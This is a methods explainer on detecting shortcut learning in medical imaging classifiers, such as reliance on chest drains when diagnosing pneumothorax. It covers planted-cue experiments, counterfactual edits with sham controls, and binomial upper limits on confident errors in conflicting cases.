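This collection has a shortcut strength of 0.84 and contains 1,021 conflicting cases, which is enough to estimate C to within about 3 points if each image comes from a different patient. Images of the same patient are not independent, so the tester should calculate confidence intervals over patients.

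Before running the model, the tester fixes the decision threshold and the levels of ρ. Otherwise, the tester could easily report only a level at which the product looks good. Sensible levels are the strength found in the training data, if known, 0.5, and a reversed value such as 0.05. Few hospitals will see the reversed mixture, but testing it helps reveal a shortcut because that is where a shortcut lowers accuracy most. The report should give the accuracy at each level with its interval, along with the four group results used to calculate it.

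### Chest-drain test sets with one group missing

The study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues came close to this procedure. It used three CheXpert test sets, in which all, half or none of the pneumothorax patients had a drain. Each set had equal numbers of patients with and without a pneumothorax, so drain and diagnosis agreed in 100%, 75% and 50% of cases respectively. The AUCs were 0.85, 0.81 and 0.77.

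That value lies almost exactly halfway between the other two, as expected. The comparison patients here never have a drain, so the AUC is a simple average over pneumothorax patients with and without a drain, and in this special case it follows a straight line.

No test set contained a drain without a pneumothorax, so the experiment can show how much easier the model finds a treated pneumothorax but not how often a drain causes a false positive. The set with an agreement of 0.5 contains no drains at all, so it is not balanced, and it measures performance without the cue rather than performance when the cue misleads. The full loss of performance may therefore be larger than these figures suggest. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging labelled the CheXpert drains and discarded images on which they could not agree, which may have removed the less obvious drains.

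Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The gap between the all-drain and no-drain sets was 10 points of AUC with 4,000 images and 8 points with 24,000. On the NIH archive, the gap was 17 points with the smallest training set and 16 with the largest, and it was smaller in between. Adding data improved the scores on every test set but left most of the gap in place.

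### Are the conflicting cases simply harder?

The accuracy line can slope even if the model doesn't use the shortcut. A model that never uses the drain might find 98% of large pneumothoraces but 70% of small ones. If the pneumothorax is large in 90% of patients with a drain and 40% of those without, the model's sensitivity is 95% in the first group and 81% in the second. Even if its specificity is the same in both groups, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.07. A tester who looked only at the slope would wrongly conclude that the model relies on drains.

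The tester can control for severity by having a radiologist measure each pneumothorax and comparing treated and untreated patients only within the same size range. In the imaginary example, the difference in accuracy then disappears, but a model that does use the drain would still do better on treated patients.

Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH archive, on the Munich collection, where annotators had recorded the widest gap between lung and chest wall as under 1 cm, 1–2 cm or over 2 cm. In these groups, 72%, 76% and 72% of patients had a drain, so untreated pneumothoraces were not noticeably smaller than treated ones. When CheXNet had to rank untreated pneumothorax patients above controls who had a drain, its AUC was 0.59 for small pneumothoraces, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.55 for large ones. When the pneumothorax patients had drains and the controls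 did not, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88 in every size group.

A gap of more than 2 cm is easy to see, yet the model ranked those patients barely better than chance. Differences in size cannot explain that, but the controls with drains may have been unusual in other ways. Such patients have often had surgery or a recent pneumothorax, and their lungs may look abnormal for reasons other than the drain. Matching the controls on the reason for the drain would help, if the records include it.

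Severity matching can also count in a model's favour. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) compared several models on about half of the same hospital's images. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. A prototype trained mostly on image-level labels had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumothoraces without a drain and 0.77 for those with one. A later prototype, which learned only from pneumothoraces that annotators had outlined in the image, had AUCs of 0.83 without a drain and 0.89 with one. For pneumothoraces over 1 cm, a drain no longer made a statistically significant difference to the later prototype's performance.

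The remaining gap therefore came mainly from small pneumothoraces. The untreated ones may have been harder to see, or the model may have relied on the drain when the lung showed few signs of pneumothorax. The size groups are too coarse to distinguish between these explanations. A non-significant difference is also weaker evidence of no difference than a narrow interval around zero, particularly since only 101 of the untreated pneumothoraces in the test set were larger than 1 cm. The later prototype also had the advantage that about 3% of its training images came from the test hospital.

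Matching controls only for measured variables. Two pneumothoraces of equal width can differ in position, and treated patients may have clearer images or other illnesses. A result well below chance, such as the AUC of 0.226 that Kina and Petersen measured on conflicting cases, is much stronger evidence of a shortcut, because difficulty alone does not make a model tend to score negative cases above positive ones.

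### Planting the association in the training data

Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by creating the association on purpose, because they then know what the model could have learned. They can also check whether changing the association's strength in the test data exposes a shortcut that the model has very probably learned.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients at one US hospital. The task was to tell image slices with tumour from slices without. For one experiment, they took the tumour slices in the training and validation sets only from patients scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla, and the tumour-free slices only from patients scanned at 3 tesla, so field strength predicted the label perfectly. The test set came from 150 other patients, chosen at random. Each of them could contribute slices of both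 kinds, so field strength was of little use for predicting the label there.

When the planted cue was the scanner's field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla), ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached an accuracy of 0.99 in validation and 0.52 on the test set. If the cue matched the label as it had in training for about half of the test slices, and the network still got 99% of those right, it got only about 5% of the others right. When the cue was the vertical orientation of the image, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.52. Won and colleagues repeated both experiments ten times with different patients and got nearly the same result each time. People cannot tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye, so a reader who looked through the training set would not have noticed the field-strength cue.

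Other cues reduced accuracy much less, although they also matched the label perfectly in training. Test accuracy was 0.72 when the cue was the patient's ethnicity, 0.71 for menopausal status and 0.74 for the type of surgery, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for networks trained without a planted association. The training sets differed in size, which makes the comparison slightly less exact. Even so, a strong association in the data is not enough to produce a strong shortcut, because the cue must also be easier for the network to detect than the disease.

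Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers used weaker associations and also tested networks with the association reversed. The 2024 study with the handwritten digits also covered chest X-rays. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) planted two cues at once, each agreeing with the label 90% of the time. The largest study, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), is a benchmark with 95% agreement in training. The table gives the results for networks trained in the ordinary way; "reversed" means that cue and label disagree about as often as they agreed in training.

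| Study | Task (cue) | Measure | Same as training | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Fluid around the lung (sex) | AUC | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 |
| Fay and colleagues | Age group from brain MRI (sex, source study) | Accuracy | 96% | 70% | 27% |
| Fay and colleagues | Fluid around the lung (sex, age) | Accuracy | 83% | 64% | 43% |
| Müller and Berens | Fluid around the lung (sex) | AUC | not reported | 0.79 | 0.46 |
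| Müller and Berens | Deposits in the retina (planted filter) | AUC | not reported | 0.92 | 0.74 |

In four of the five rows, the reversed result is worse than guessing, but a network can score this badly and still detect the disease. If the three test sets in the first row held comparable images, the formula for pairs implies an AUC of about 0.91 between patients of the same sex. That network could evidently recognise the fluid quite well, but the patient's sex had more influence on its output when the two conflicted.

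With two cues, the simple line for accuracy no longer applies, because one cue can point to the correct diagnosis while the other points to the wrong one. The tester then needs eight groups instead of four, and each additional cue doubles the number.

Müller and Berens also tested each network on the datasets' original test sets. For fluid around the lung, the AUC was 0.79, the same as on the balanced set, so only the reversed set made the network's reliance on the shortcut obvious. The retina network had an AUC of 0.99 on the original images, none of which contained the planted filter. Its result on the reversed set varied a great deal between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

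The benchmark compared remedies. Feature disentanglement splits a network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two. Rebalancing, the simplest alternative, shows the network rare combinations of disease and cue more often during training. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone raised the reversed AUC from 0.46 to 0.84, and the best disentanglement methods reached 0.85. On the retinal scans, the best disentanglement methods reached 0.98, against 0.90 for rebalancing. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict a patient's sex from the disease part of the chest network with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after the best combined method. The reversed AUCs were almost equal, so the remaining information about sex did little harm to performance.

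### How strong must the association be in training?

Müller and Berens repeated the training at several levels of agreement, up to 98%, and tested every model on the reversed set. They plotted each remedy's improvement over ordinary training, which indirectly measures how much the ordinary model relied on the cue. For the handwritten digits, the remedies brought no substantial gain until agreement exceeded 85%. At 95%, most of them added 5 to 10 points of AUC, and at 98% the best added 25 to 30. For the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. For the chest X-rays, several remedies already helped at 70 to 85%.

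There is no general threshold below which an association is safe, because a patient's sex began to matter at levels where the planted filter did not. Still, the steep rise towards 98% is a reason for caution about pooled collections in which nearly every diseased case comes from one source.

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) pointed out early on a weakness in experiments of this kind. Researchers have to select different patients to strengthen the association between sex and disease, so the training sets also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

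In their first experiment, Jabbour and colleagues compared only the two extremes. They trained some networks on X-rays in which an attribute such as sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, and others on sets of similar size in which the two were not associated. They then tested all the networks on patients with no such association. When the attribute was sex, the AUC for heart failure at their own hospital was 0.81 for networks trained without the association and 0.66 for those trained with it. For pneumonia in two public collections, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. When the attribute was a pacemaker, the AUC did not drop, but few patients had one and the margins of error were large.

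They then added a cue without changing which patients were included. They blurred every X-ray slightly, using one of two blur settings, and in the training data the setting matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly. Moving the two settings closer together made the cue harder to detect. Networks trained to recognise the blur itself achieved AUCs of 0.98 for the easy version, 0.85 for the moderate one and 0.73 for the difficult one. The easy and moderate versions significantly reduced performance on test images in which blur and diagnosis were unrelated, but the difficult version did not, even though it predicted the diagnosis just as well in the training data.

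The same method let them vary the strength of the shortcut in training without changing the set of images. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia, setting the correlation between blur and pneumonia anywhere from −1 to 1. Then they froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer to detect heart failure, with blur and heart failure perfectly associated. With the easy and moderate blurs, the network performed well when the earlier correlation was weak, but its performance dropped sharply as that correlation approached −1 or 1. With the difficult blur, the earlier correlation made little difference.

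## What does altering the suspected cue in an image reveal?

In a paired test, the tester adds or removes the suspected cue in an image, leaves the patient's anatomy and disease unchanged, and runs the model on both versions. Because both versions show the same patient, the test avoids the unrecorded differences between patients that remain after matching. Most imaging models always give the same score for the same image, so any difference between the two scores must come from the edit.

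### Flip rate and change in score

The flip rate is the share of images whose diagnosis changes after the edit. The mean change in score is the average of the edited image's score minus the original's. In this invented example, five patients have a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and the decision threshold is 0.5:

| Patient | Score with drain | Score after removal | Change | Diagnosis flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
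| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | no |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.25 | no |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | yes |
| D | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.45 | yes |
| E | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | no |

The flip rate is 40% and the mean change is −0.25. With a threshold of 0.65, patient B's diagnosis would flip too and the rate would be 60%, while the mean change would stay the same. A tester should therefore report both the flip rate and the mean change.

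Removing the drain turns each of these aligned cases into a conflicting one. The model detects four of the five pneumothoraces before the edit and two afterwards, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. Differences in severity cannot explain the fall, because the patients are the same. Adding drains to images of healthy patients would measure how often the drains cause false alarms.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. If removing the drain raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the mean change is zero, but the mean absolute change, which ignores the sign, is 0.2. The mean absolute change includes every change in score, even those caused by a clumsy edit, whereas a shortcut should move most scores in the same direction. Counting how many predictions flip in each direction helps, and a statistical test for paired counts can check whether the imbalance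 exceeds chance.

### Ways of altering an image

The simplest edit is to cover part of the image with a black patch. This works for a text marker in the corner, but a patch over a chest drain would also hide some of the lung.

Pasting a cue into an image works well for artificial cues because a tester can reproduce them exactly. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) burned a hospital marker into the chest X-rays in 6% of the studies as a planted shortcut for "abnormal". They trained a classifier on the X-rays and their reports, then searched for small edits that changed its predictions. Because they knew where the marker was, they could check the regions the search found, which overlapped closely with the marker.

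Drains and pacemakers are harder to add or remove convincingly, so researchers use diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images by removing noise. To edit an X-ray, the software adds enough noise to obscure its details but keep the broad anatomy. It then removes the noise in small steps, steering the image towards a version without the cue.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents FastDiME, which uses a separate network that recognises the cue to guide its edits. The method penalises departures from the original image. Halfway through, it starts restoring the original pixels wherever the image has changed little, which confines the edit to a small area. FastDiME edited 1,000 photographs of faces in 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the method it builds on.

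### Does the change in score track the strength of the shortcut?

Weng and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased cases had the cue. At 50%, the data were balanced. The X-rays came from CheXpert and the NIH archive, and the photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2018, a public collection. They then ran each classifier on a balanced test set and on a copy in which FastDiME had removed the cue where it was present and added it where it was absent. The test sets contained 388 images for pacemakers, 1,728 for chest drains and 508 for ruler marks. The table gives the mean absolute change in score:

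| Diagnosis (cue) | Cue in 100% of diseased training cases | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (pacemaker) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax (chest drain) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion (ruler marks) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In every row, the change shrinks as the association in training weakens, but it does not reach zero. Pacemakers were not associated with the label in the balanced data, yet the scores of the classifier trained on it still moved by 0.12, probably because the edits changed other things too. The signed change separates the classifiers better. Removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.14 on average at 75%, but raised it by 0.01 at 50%.

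For the classifier with the strongest association, adding a drain raised the pneumothorax score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Incomplete removal is a likely reason for the difference. In a separate check on images that contained the cue, FastDiME's edits changed the confidence of a cue-recognising network by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. A small change in a model's output after such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores drains.

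### Hiding the disease instead of the cue

A tester can also cover the region a doctor would examine and measure how well the model still performs, which does not require naming a cue in advance. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of truth* (2024; journal version 2025), using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and five findings, including pneumonia and pneumothorax. They trained separate networks on full images, images with the lungs blacked out and images showing only the lungs. They used masks that followed the outline of the lungs and rectangular masks that enclosed them, because the outline itself carries information.

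With the whole rectangle hidden in both training and testing, the AUC was still at least 0.74 for every finding. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. The X-rays therefore contain a good deal of predictive information outside the lungs, much as the text markers did in the mammography study by Tsue and colleagues.

To see whether an ordinary network uses that information, Sourget and colleagues tested the network trained on full images. For all five findings, it did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. On images cut to the exact lung outline, its AUC for three findings was near or below 0.5. The black surroundings, which the network had never seen in training, may have caused some of that loss.

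Information outside the lungs can be a real sign of disease rather than a shortcut. An enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are covered, and fluid around the lung can extend beyond the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the masked images. Of the 35 findings in the images with hidden lungs, the resident identified two, one of which was an enlarged heart. The sample was small and had only one reader, but hiding the lungs seems to have left little that a doctor would recognise.

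They also tested glaucoma detection on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on images showing only the disc. With the disc hidden, it fell to 0.58, or to 0.44 with a rectangular mask. This is roughly what one would expect from a model without a shortcut.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0 for the network trained only on discs. The network was evidently responding to the size of the visible area, although disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. A model can therefore rely on the wrong feature even when it uses the right part of the image.

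### What a change in output proves

If editing the image changes the model's output, the model is responding to something the edit altered. To attribute the change to the drain, testers need evidence that the edit altered nothing else that affects the output.

An unchanged output is harder to interpret. The edit may have left part of the cue behind, or the model may use another cue that accompanies it, such as the patient's position in bed. *PRISM* (2025) uses text prompts to remove medical devices from X-rays, and reports that a classifier still detected devices in the edited images. The paper attributes this to the classifier having learned to associate devices with fluid around the lungs, but traces of the device left by the edit could produce the same result.

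A hospital also cannot use a high flip rate to predict how many patients the model will misdiagnose, since that depends on the share of the hospital's cases in which the cue conflicts with the correct diagnosis.

### Sham edits

Removing a drain from an image can leave smoothed texture or a faint seam, which may itself change the model's diagnosis. A sham edit controls for this by using the same tool to alter an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the drain intact. If removing drains flips 40% of diagnoses and the sham edit flips 10%, only the difference of 30 percentage points is evidence of a shortcut.

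Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used sham edits for the opposite purpose, to test whether models respond to the removal of a lesion. Nine commercial image-and-text models were only 27 to 47 percentage points more likely to report no lesion or refer the case to a doctor after the lesion was erased than after a sham edit. Gurram also edited a ring just outside the lesion, since a model may be more sensitive to edits near the area it is examining. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a similar control when covering regions of an image, placing a mask over an irrelevant area.

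Generated images need a further control because the generator redraws the whole X-ray, including parts that were not meant to change. A tester can run the editor with no change requested and see whether the model's score moves. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran an editor this way in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, and it distorted the area around the lungs when it was only partly adapted to a new dataset. Full adaptation largely removed the distortion. Hasić and colleagues accept a changed prediction only if it persists through several rounds of adding noise to the edited image and reconstructing it. This makes it less likely that the model is reacting to a faint pixel pattern.

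### Expert review

An edit to the suspected cue can also add or remove signs of disease. The generator learns from the same kind of hospital data as the diagnostic model, so it may have learned that drains and collapsed lungs occur together. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk. To reduce it, they trained the network that guides the removal of medical cues only on diseased patients, among whom a drain cannot indicate who has the disease.

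In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added findings to chest X-rays and had a radiologist and a radiology resident review 800 of the results. The reviewers judged 93% realistic, but an enlarged heart often appeared when the prompt had asked for something else. This happened in 92% of images with added fluid in the lungs and 35–50% of those with other added findings. Four existing models then gave higher scores for findings that the prompts had not requested, which Cooke and colleagues interpreted as shortcut learning. Some of the increase may have been correct, though, because many of the edited images did show an enlarged heart.

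Checking that edited images look realistic is therefore not enough. In Gurram's study, two trainee physicians could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, yet they still called the finding present in 54.7% of their readings of images with an erased lesion. Reviewers of a drain edit should judge separately whether the drain has gone, whether the pneumothorax looks the same and whether anything new has appeared. They should review a mix of edited and original images without knowing which are which. Cooke and colleagues included no real images for comparison, which they say may have made their results look better. They also warn that an edit may contain changes too subtle for a human reader to see.

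Editing tools can differ widely in how often reviewers accept their edits. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), blinded readers accepted 93.3% of 240 edits made with the paper's own method and 82.1% of those made with RadEdit, an earlier one. A tester can exclude the rejected edits before calculating the flip rate.

### Cues spread over the whole image

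Scanner noise is present throughout an image, so covering one region cannot remove it, and the tester has to change the whole image instead. Sourget and colleagues point out that heat maps, which mark the regions that influenced a prediction, may also miss such a cue.

Xing and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug company GSK, edited X-ray images to test whether models relied on the direction of the beam, which affects the appearance of the entire chest. They trained ten models to detect fluid around the lung, each on data with a stronger association between beam direction and fluid than the last. When they edited the images to show the other direction, the flip rate was 11% for the model trained without the association and 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models, so it was a poor indicator of how much they relied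 on beam direction.

Edits to the whole image are more likely to alter the signs of disease. Xing and colleagues tested their editor by using a separate network to check the edited images for fluid. The network's result matched the original label in only 73% of images after the editor changed the beam direction, compared with 83% after it changed the patient's apparent age. The network makes mistakes, but some of the mismatches may have occurred because the edit changed the fluid.

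Real images provide an independent check because they contain no editing traces. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that simulated scanner changes in chest X-rays and mammograms tracked the loss of performance on real data better than simple changes, such as to brightness or contrast, did. For chest drains, the tester can compare the fall in sensitivity after editing them out with the difference in sensitivity between real images of treated and untreated patients. If the edits have a much larger effect, they have probably damaged the images. If they have a much smaller one, removal may be incomplete, or the untreated cases may be harder for other reasons.

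The FastDiME experiment shows this kind of mismatch. When every diseased training case had the cue, the pacemaker classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 on real images with the same association to 0.58 on balanced real images, and the drain classifier's fell from 0.98 to 0.65. The two losses are similar, yet editing changed the scores almost three times as much for pacemakers as for drains. The edited images alone would have made the drain classifier seem much less dependent on its shortcut than it was.

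## How can a statistical test set a limit on confident errors?

A tester can count how often a model is confidently wrong on conflicting cases, then calculate the highest true error rate compatible with that count. The model passes only if this upper limit is below a rate the tester chose beforehand. A small sample gives a high limit, so a model cannot pass just because the tester found few conflicting cases.

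### Why confident errors matter

A model's confidence is the score it gives to the answer it reports. A pneumothorax score of 0.97 is a "yes" with 0.97 confidence, and a score of 0.03 is a "no" with the same confidence. If the confidence threshold is 0.9, scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 count as confident, and a wrong answer in either range is a confident error.

A doctor may look again at an X-ray if the software's confidence in its answer is 0.55 but accept the answer if it is 0.97. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for systems that build this into the workflow. The software acts on answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and refers the rest to a clinician. Under this design, a clinician gets the chance to correct an error only if the software's confidence was below the threshold.

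This design works only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested eight image-and-text models that output a numerical confidence, using brain MRI slices from tumour patients and healthy volunteers. MedGemma-4B's average confidence was 0.95, yet it missed more than half of the lesions. Gemma-4-12B was as confident when it wrongly reported a tumour (0.970 on average) as when it was right (0.969). The study did not look for shortcuts, but they are one possible cause of such errors. For example, if a model uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, a clearly visible drain raises its score just as much in a patient without a pneumothorax as in a patient with one.

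### Do shortcuts make models overconfident?

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared networks trained to detect pneumothorax on nearly identical sets of CheXpert images. One set was clean, and the others contained a planted shortcut that matched the diagnosis perfectly, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. They attached a simple classifier to each layer and measured confidence as the average distance of its scores from 0.5. The networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than the one trained on clean images. The excess confidence appeared in the earliest layers with noise and mainly in the later layers with squares.

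The same networks also made many mistakes. When noise was a perfect shortcut in training, sensitivity was 100% in cases that matched the shortcut and 0% in cases that conflicted with it. The gap was still 45 percentage points when the association in training was 75%. The networks' high confidence suggests that many of these errors were confident, but Boland and colleagues report only average confidence, not the number of confident errors.

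Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same patterns with real chest drains in MedCLIP. Their classifier was overconfident on images with and without drains. In patients without a pneumothorax, its average confidence in the later layers was higher on images labeled as having a drain. This fits the results for planted squares, but correct answers could also produce high average confidence, and some drain labels were wrong.

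Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) came closer to counting confident errors in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, which covered chest X-rays and four other datasets. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lung in CheXpert images, where chest tubes and other support devices often accompany the fluid. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had fluid and whether they had a device, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the remaining answers. Overall accuracy improved, but in the group with the lowest accuracy it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because that group contained a disproportionate share of the confident errors. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was associated with gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, meaning the network was more likely to be wrong about those faces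 when it was more confident.

Discarding uncertain answers can therefore leave patients with conflicting cues worse off relative to everyone else. This problem largely disappeared when Jones and colleagues trained networks to be about equally accurate in every group, but that method requires labeling the cue in the training data.

Comparing several copies of a model may reveal overconfidence that testing a single copy does not. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained sets of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes, and coloured 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images according to class. They tested the networks on zeros, which had not appeared in training. After training with a strong colour cue, each network was almost fully confident about most of the zeros, but the three gave conflicting answers. The networks disagreed less with the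 weakest cue, and without any colour they showed varying degrees of doubt.

However, agreement between copies does not prove that a shortcut is absent. Wimmer and colleagues point out that all copies may learn the same one. When every training image contained a single coloured pixel as the cue, the networks began to agree again later in training.

Earlier work had found that a cue alone can produce a confident answer. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with a matching background in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training images. They tested the networks on landscapes without birds, using a detector meant to flag unfamiliar images. The detector missed 60% of the landscapes when 50% of the training backgrounds matched, and 74% when 70% or 90% did, although results varied by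 about 12 points between training runs. The networks classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

### A well-calibrated model can be wrong in every conflicting case

A model is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of disease, so that 95% of patients with a score of 0.95 have the disease. Calibration is useful, but it does not limit confident errors on conflicting cases.

On the 1,000 X-rays with ρ = 0.95, a model could give every image with a drain a score of 0.95 and every other image a score of 0.05. Of the 500 patients with a drain, 475 (95%) have a pneumothorax, as do 25 (5%) of the 500 without a drain. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on this test set, but with a confidence threshold of 0.9, it makes a confident error in all 50 conflicting cases.

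### The test step by step

1. Choose the cue and define which cases conflict.
2. Fix the confidence threshold, the tolerated rate of confident errors and the number of cases. A hospital might choose 0.9, 1% and 500 patients.
3. Collect the conflicting cases, check their labels and run the model on them.
4. Count the confident errors.
5. Calculate the upper limit for the true rate. The model passes only if the limit is below the tolerated rate.

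The usual choice for the fifth step is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and is reliable even when errors are rare. For k confident errors in n cases, the limit U is the true rate at which a sample of this size would contain k or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. A spreadsheet can calculate U as the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If there are no errors, the formula simplifies to U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

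If a model makes no confident errors in 50 conflicting cases, the upper limit on its confident error rate is 5.8%, because a model that is confidently wrong in 5.8% of all such cases would still have a 5% chance of making no confident errors in 50. The set of 1,000 X-rays has only 50 conflicting cases, so it cannot show that the rate is below 5%, however well the model does.

With a one-sided 95% confidence limit, a model whose true rate of confident errors is at or above the tolerated rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. Some programs report a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives an upper limit of 7.1% for the same 50 cases. The test plan should specify which version it uses.

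### How many cases are enough?

The number of conflicting cases required depends on the tolerated rate and on how many confident errors occur:

| Confident errors | To show a rate under 5% | Under 2% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 cases | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

A test with exactly 299 cases will fail many good models. If a model's true rate is 0.5%, half the tolerated rate of 1%, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A failed test can therefore mean that the sample was too small, so the result should include the observed rate as well as the limit.

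The Munich X-ray collection that Rudolph and colleagues described has 1,021 conflicting cases. If each comes from a different patient, a model could make four confident errors and the test could still show that its true error rate is below 1%. A hospital may want separate limits for misses and false alarms, because they are different problems. If each limit were 1%, the model could make no confident errors on the 394 cases with an untreated pneumothorax and only one on the 627 cases with a drain but no pneumothorax.

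Whatever the sample size, the limit applies only to patients like those in the sample. For example, one of Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' models met a 5% error target on healthy volunteers without referring any case to a clinician, but it missed more than half of the lesions in tumour patients.

### Why the threshold has to come first

Suppose a model makes five errors in 50 conflicting cases, with confidences of 0.91, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97. If the tester then sets the confidence threshold at 0.98, no error counts as confident, and the formula gives a limit of 5.8%. That limit is meaningless, because the tester could have removed the errors this way whatever the true rate was. The 5% chance of wrongly passing a model assumes that the threshold does not depend on the results.

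Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every threshold after seeing the outcomes. No threshold for any of the eight models selected a set of answers from the tumour patients with an error rate of 5% or less. This is strong evidence against using those confidence scores for that purpose, because the search had the advantage of hindsight. They note that a threshold that met the limit in such a search would not be guaranteed to meet it on new data.

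A tester can choose a threshold on one set of patients and test it on another. Testers can also choose among several thresholds on the same patients if they list the thresholds in advance and make each limit stricter. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a classifier of everyday photographs, with 315 combinations of confidence measure, threshold and sample size. It divided the permitted 5% chance of a false conclusion equally among them (a Bonferroni correction). Showing an error rate below 1% would then take 871 cases without an error, compared with 299 for a single test. With only 250 labelled images, *ShiftGuard* could not establish even a 5% limit on the error rate for two of the five confidence measures.

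The tester also has to fix the sample size before testing begins. Otherwise, a tester might examine 299 cases, find one confident error, and then add 174 more cases to reach the 473 in the table. Allowing this gives a model with a true confident-error rate of exactly 1% two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The probability keeps rising if the tester adds more cases after each failure.

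### Counting patients instead of images

The binomial formula assumes that cases are independent, but several X-rays of the same patient are not. A model that is confidently wrong about one of them will probably be wrong about the others.

If 299 images without a confident error come from only 60 patients, the limit is 1% when based on images but 4.9% when based on patients. The tester should therefore count each patient once, and can count a patient as a confident error if the model is confidently wrong on any of that patient's images. The plan also has to include this rule, because a patient with many images has more chances to count as an error.

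### Confident errors as a share of which cases?

Suppose a test includes 400 conflicting cases, and the model answers 100 of them confidently but gets four of those wrong. Confident errors then make up 1% of all conflicting cases, with an upper limit of 2.3%, and 4% of the confident answers, with an upper limit of 8.9%.

The lower rate estimates how often a patient with a conflicting cue receives a confident wrong answer. The higher rate estimates how often a confident answer about such a patient is wrong, which is what a doctor reading that answer needs to know. A tester should specify the denominator in advance and report both rates.

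Dividing the number of confident errors by all conflicting cases lets the tester know the sample size before running the model. But a model can then pass by rarely being confident. The test plan can prevent this by also requiring confident answers in a minimum share of cases. Dividing by the number of confident answers avoids the problem, but the tester has to collect more cases because that number is unknown until the model has run.

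### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Another approach is to compare conflicting cases with aligned ones. Suppose the model makes three confident errors in the 50 conflicting cases (6%) and 19 in the 950 aligned ones (2%). Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least three of the 22 errors would fall among the 50 conflicting cases if errors were distributed at random over all 1,000. That probability is 9%, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

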